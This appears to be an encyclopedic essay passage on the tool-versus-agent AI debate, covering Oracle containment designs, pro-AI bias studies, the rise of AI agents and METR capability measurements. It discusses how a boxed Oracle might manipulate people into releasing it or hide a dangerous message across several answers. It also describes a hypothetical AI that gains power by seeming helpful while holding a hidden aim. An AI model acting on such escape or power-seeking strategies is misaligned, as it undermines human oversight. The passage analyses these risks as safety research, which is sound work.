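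Armstrong ended the essay by recommending Oracles as a more sensible approach for anyone not trying to build a full Friendly AI. A critic objected that an Oracle that could advise people on what to do was just the kind of tool he had been attacking. Armstrong answered that people already knew Oracles were dangerous and could think about how to use them safely, while Karnofsky had presented tools as safe by definition. His answer gave a reason for caution but no technical difference between the machines, and he offered a technical remedy five years later.

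Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, started from the most pessimistic assumptions. Their Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. They proposed two designs that would give useful answers even so. The counterfactual Oracle answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes:

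1. People ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the Oracle produces an answer *o*.
2. A random process occasionally triggers an "erasure", which hides the answer from everyone.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the Oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people see the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the Oracle according to the accuracy of its answer.

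The reward is R = I × S(F, *o*), where I equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − *o*)². The Oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F in a world where its answer stays hidden. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is 0 whenever someone reads its answer.

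Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual Oracle learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions. Those predictions didn't account for people's reactions, so its error on the public results never fell to zero.

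That is an advantage for some questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of someone who asks about future risks, hoping the warning will prevent them. It also proposes a variant that erases answers only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers.

Their other design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe, in the extreme case just yes or no. The answer that would secure its release is not on the list. People read the answer, act on it, and reward the Oracle according to what happens, so it can still make self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same whether or not anyone heard it. The Oracle must also pursue only the reward for its current answer, or it might combine several harmless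 answers into a dangerous message. The same could happen with two Oracles that each supplied half of a long answer, if people could not check the first half before asking for the second.

These restrictions make the Oracles less useful, as Armstrong acknowledged in *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to them. Users can no longer ask whatever they like or clarify a request in conversation. Suppose they want to know which of a million research projects to fund. They could ask a low-bandwidth Oracle to choose one, fund it together with another picked at random, and reward the Oracle if its choice did better over the year. With a counterfactual Oracle, they would have to commit to funding two random projects whenever an erasure occurred, so that there was a real result to score. In both cases people supply the options, so the Oracle cannot add a plan to put the AI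 in charge, or the unexpected cure that Karnofsky hoped a tool would discover.

One contestant suggested asking a counterfactual Oracle to predict the most useful message its users would write to themselves a week later, but saw a danger in all such long answers. If a hostile AI took control while the answer was hidden, the Oracle would accurately predict a message written by that AI. The Oracle could then pass on a manipulative text without any motive to manipulate. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises a more basic difficulty. The ideal Oracle would ignore every effect of its predictions, but nobody knows how to reliably train one. Armstrong and O'Rourke specify what earns a reward, but a trained system might still take account of other things.

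### Whether language models recommend AI

Several recent experiments have tested whether language models favour AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what business to start. AI appeared in about 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did. The researchers asked for the best or most promising options at the time, which probably raised the figure.

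Trabelsi and colleagues also asked the models to estimate salaries. Replacing an ordinary job title with a matched AI-related one, while leaving other details unchanged, raised the estimate by about 10%, although the actual difference between the matched jobs was under 3%. This is good evidence of a bias towards AI as a field, but recommending a degree in AI does not give the model more control.

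Delegation is closer to Armstrong's subject. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed eight models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers. They then asked each model to bet $100 on which would do better next time. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. In 2024 most of the models favoured the algorithm, often even when it was the weaker predictor. In a January 2026 repeat, newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were much better at choosing the stronger predictor and favoured the algorithm only slightly. But when asked directly whom they trusted, the newer models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the older ones had.

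The algorithm in that test was not the model itself. Models also tend to prefer text written by language models, but *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing.

Armstrong expected a tool to recommend a larger role for itself because that plan would really work better, so even an impartial tool would recommend it. This part of the argument appears to be untested. To test it, researchers would have to give a model several plans that differed in how much control it would have, with independent evidence of how well each would work. They could then check whether the model recommended more control than the evidence justified, and whether it described that control accurately.

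## How developers turned AI tools into agents

Armstrong's 2014 argument concerned plans that a tool might recommend. A tool can also become an agent if its users decide they would rather not carry out its advice themselves. Even if its reports are honest and its plans modest, having a person carry out the plans may not be worth it. The AI agents now in use came about through people's choices like these.

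### Early warnings about a "master" program

In May 2011, Tallinn warned Karnofsky in their correspondence that a pure predictor was inherently unstable, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. The predictor would need no goal of its own. The program would query it for the action that best served the program's goal, perform that action and repeat. In Tallinn's example, the program keeps querying the predictor for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

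Karnofsky agreed that the extra program would probably be easy to write, but he did not expect people to want it. Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the car to it, and he called that "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He thought people would only connect software to something that acts if they were very confident it was safe. Reasonable people did find the idea tempting, and companies have since put driverless taxis on public roads. They tested the taxis for years first, as he would have expected.

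Tallinn also expected competition to remove people from the process, because if several groups had such systems, each would want to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted this but thought it hardly mattered. Whoever switched on the first system could use its advice to build superweapons and take control, and would not want to let the AI act on its own. His answer depends on one group having a decisive lead. But several companies have released models of similar ability within months of one another, which is closer to what Tallinn described.

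By 2012, Karnofsky was arguing that the answer to the race for power was security against reckless builders, because people greedy enough to ignore ordinary caution were unlikely to slow down to add a theory of Friendliness. This is a fair point about the value of the Singularity Institute's research, but it does not show that people would be content with tools.

In the discussion *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one reader listed self-driving cars, trading algorithms and autopilots, and concluded that tools would not remain tools for long. Another compared agents to the atomic bomb, which scientists built once they knew it was possible. A third replied that nobody seemed to have built cobalt bombs, but granted that those need huge infrastructure, while an agent might need only know-how. Training a leading model now takes enormous data centres, which governments could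 in principle control, but adding a master program to a finished model takes very little infrastructure.

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong wrote that tools worked well for finding routes, but that agents would be much more useful for plans involving research and experiments. Each step in such plans depends on the last result, so a tool would have to stop and report after every experiment. He also suspected that developers might not be able to build a superintelligent AI without giving it goals at some stage. If they failed to remove those goals completely, the supposed tool would be an agent that used people to carry out its plans.

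Karnofsky had argued that software normally makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate their memory and cars adjust their fuel mix automatically, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overestimate how common interactive software is because it is the small part they notice. Programmers usually leave the human out because human advice costs too much or adds too little.

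Karnofsky replied to the efficiency argument that building tools would probably produce useful AI faster than working out a theory of safety first. His reply concerned how to develop AI and did not address how people would use it once it worked. His own procedure for testing AIXI eventually allowed "more automation" once the program had reliably produced safe plans, so even he did not expect people to approve every action forever.

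### Why agents are worth more

The writer Gwern Branwen developed these points into a general argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which he later revised. Gwern argues that users want agents, and that the ability to choose actions also makes a system more intelligent. He points out that people who ask for directions really want to be at their destination without having to drive.

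He explains the cost of keeping a person involved with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one slow step limits a whole process. Suppose human approval takes a share *h* of the total time and the AI's work takes the rest. If the AI becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

If human approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed of the process. Removing the person helps more as the AI improves. It would make the process twice as fast at the AI's original speed, and 101 times as fast once the AI is 100 times faster. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that kept a person involved in every decision could not compete.

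The pressure is weaker where approval is a small part of the work. If reading a plan takes 1% of a project's time, the AI can speed the project up almost a hundredfold before the reading becomes the limit. Armstrong worried about plans to change the whole world, and a few weeks spent reading such a plan would be a short delay. Users can also keep the right to approve a plan and let the AI carry it out, which falls between Karnofsky's definitions of a tool and an agent.

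Human involvement may also stop improving the result. Gwern describes advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. People who routinely defer to a program also lose the skill they would need to correct it, so keeping them in the process does not guarantee safety.

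### Why acting can improve the answers

Gwern argues that agents would also give better advice than tools, which removes one reason people might keep using tools. An agent can choose to only answer, so it should at least match a tool, and it will do better whenever some action helps. He admits that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that training an agent can take far more computation.

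His evidence comes from programs that choose what to learn from. For example, a program might have to locate a cutoff between 0 and 1 by finding out whether individual numbers lie above or below it. If the numbers arrive at random, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to reduce its error to ε. If it chooses each number itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of 0.001, that means about 10 numbers instead of 1,000.

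Programs benefit similarly from choosing which part of an input to examine, or how long to work on a problem. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. That made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never occurred in those games.

These examples are actions only in a broad sense. A program that picks its next example or plays Go against itself changes nothing outside the computer, and Karnofsky could have allowed both. He let a tool collect data through a fixed set of safe actions, and in 2011 he accepted that a program could learn chess by trial and error, because programmers can simulate the game exactly. They cannot simulate a biology laboratory nearly as well. Gwern's argument is a problem for tool AI mainly in work of that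 kind, where the AI would learn most by running experiments itself.

Some critics accept that agents are useful but deny that their intelligence comes from acting. On this view, a system learns most of what it knows by predicting a fixed body of data, and a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 is a very large static predictor with a little extra training. Tools and agents would then specialise in different work, and neither would replace the other. This account of training described the leading models well in early 2023, but developers have since put much more effort into training by trial and error.

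### From text predictors to trained agents

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 after training it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Like the tool Karnofsky described, it did nothing until somebody gave it a prompt. But people with their own aims had written the text it was trained on, and Gwern was struck by how well the model could imitate an agent.

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that works much like Tallinn's master program. The user gives it a goal, and it prompts GPT-4 for the next step. It carries out that step, for instance by searching the web or running code, then gives GPT-4 the result and prompts it for another. Early versions often got stuck repeating the same steps, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 to complete long tasks.

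Developers then trained models for this kind of work. In 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Companies soon applied the same method to tasks that involve browsing the web or writing and running software. OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025, resembles a tool in that a user asks a question and receives a written report. But OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to decide for itself what to search for, what to read and when to change course.

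Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared, though it warned that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have improved as much. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, expected the faster pace to last until reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Developers still build on models trained to predict, but a good deal of the recent improvement comes from rewarding models for what they do.

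None of these steps required a model to recommend a larger role for itself. Richards wrote a loop because he wanted software that could finish a job, and companies paid for the training because customers wanted such software too.

### How much agents can do alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of nine seconds for GPT-3 and about four minutes for GPT-4. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were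 improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

A user who wants to stop checking an agent's work needs it to succeed more than half the time. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success but only about an hour at 80%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

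Work inside companies is messier than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also found weaknesses in models' judgment when it asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People can therefore still contribute when success is hard to define, which is also where developers find reinforcement learning hardest to apply.

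Mathematics would be a good test of Gwern's claim that agents give better answers, because a proof is pure information. Researchers could give a group of agents and a model that could not act the same open problem and the same amount of computation, then compare the results.

Agents looking for a proof would not need to change anything outside their computers, and they would produce a document that people could check before using it. An AI can therefore work as an agent while it looks for an answer and still serve as a tool for the people who receive the answer.

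### Later verdicts on the debate

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2023 which side had been right. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI systems were far more general than the supporters of tools had expected, yet "extremely non-agentic". Addison added that testers had needed to coax GPT-4 into acting at all. Another commenter, Habryka, disagreed, arguing that the models predict humans, who are agents themselves.

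Daniel Kokotajlo thought developers were heading towards agents and would stop only if they coordinated. He said he would admit he had been very wrong if, five years later, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions on their own. By early 2026, METR's measurements had already shown that AI systems could take long series of actions on their own.

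RobertM considered the distinction between tools and agents irrelevant to safety. RobertM argued that an AI that could plan how to change the world better than humans can would be dangerous whether or not its makers let it act, and that people on the internet had already shown they would quickly add that ability. Auto-GPT, then about a week old, supports the second claim. The first claim is Armstrong's position, and it depends on people following plans whose results they cannot foresee.

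In a separate discussion on LessWrong, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern's prediction "seems to be winning out". Another noted that language models usually understand what a request leaves unsaid. A robot run by such a model would probably not flood the room if asked to fill a cauldron. This supports Karnofsky's 2011 assumption that a program could interpret requests about as well as a person, but it also makes agents more attractive.

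Karnofsky's views have changed considerably since 2012, when he treated the programmer who unleashes an agent as someone security measures should stop. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and sells them as agents. In July of that year he told Robert Wiblin that most AI companies would race regardless of what Anthropic did, because many of the people involved did not believe in the risks or want to slow down. By then he also thought the risk could not become low without government policy. He is married to Anthropic's president and said he was not a neutral party.

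He also described how an AI that wanted power might get it by being helpful and waiting. People would come to trust it and put it "in charge of more and more stuff". Unlike Armstrong's tool, such an AI would have a hidden aim, but people would hand over control in the same way to an AI without one.

### Proposals for AI without agency

Capable tools may still be possible despite the spread of agents. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each of which performs a limited task and then stops. Together they could do everything a general agent could, including research on better AI, without any single system pursuing long-term goals. Drexler expected specialised tools to win commercially despite the advantages of agency. Companies have instead built general-purpose models, though users still mostly give them tasks with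 a definite end.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would try to explain the world and would not try to imitate or please people. One part produces theories that might account for the data, and another uses them to answer questions. It weights every theory by how probable the data make it:

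P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory), summed over the theories.

Suppose someone asks whether a proposed action would cause serious harm. The risk is 1% under one theory, which has a 90% probability of being correct, and 60% under another, which has a 10% probability. The combined risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. If the limit were 5%, the system would reject the action, even though it would have allowed it based on the more probable theory alone. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI in this way as a guardrail on agents, as well as to help human researchers. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

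The guardrail proposal assumes that other people will build agents, so it does not depend on tools winning in the market. But the guardrail needs a definition of harm, and it will let through anything that definition leaves out, as with Armstrong's "objective" summaries. Gwern's argument also applies, since a system that cannot choose its own experiments may learn more slowly than one that can. A user could also ask a Scientist AI which action would best achieve some goal, connect the answer to a program that carries it out, and repeat the question, as Tallinn described in 2011. To prevent this, the makers of the Scientist AI would have to control who could use it and what users could connect to it.
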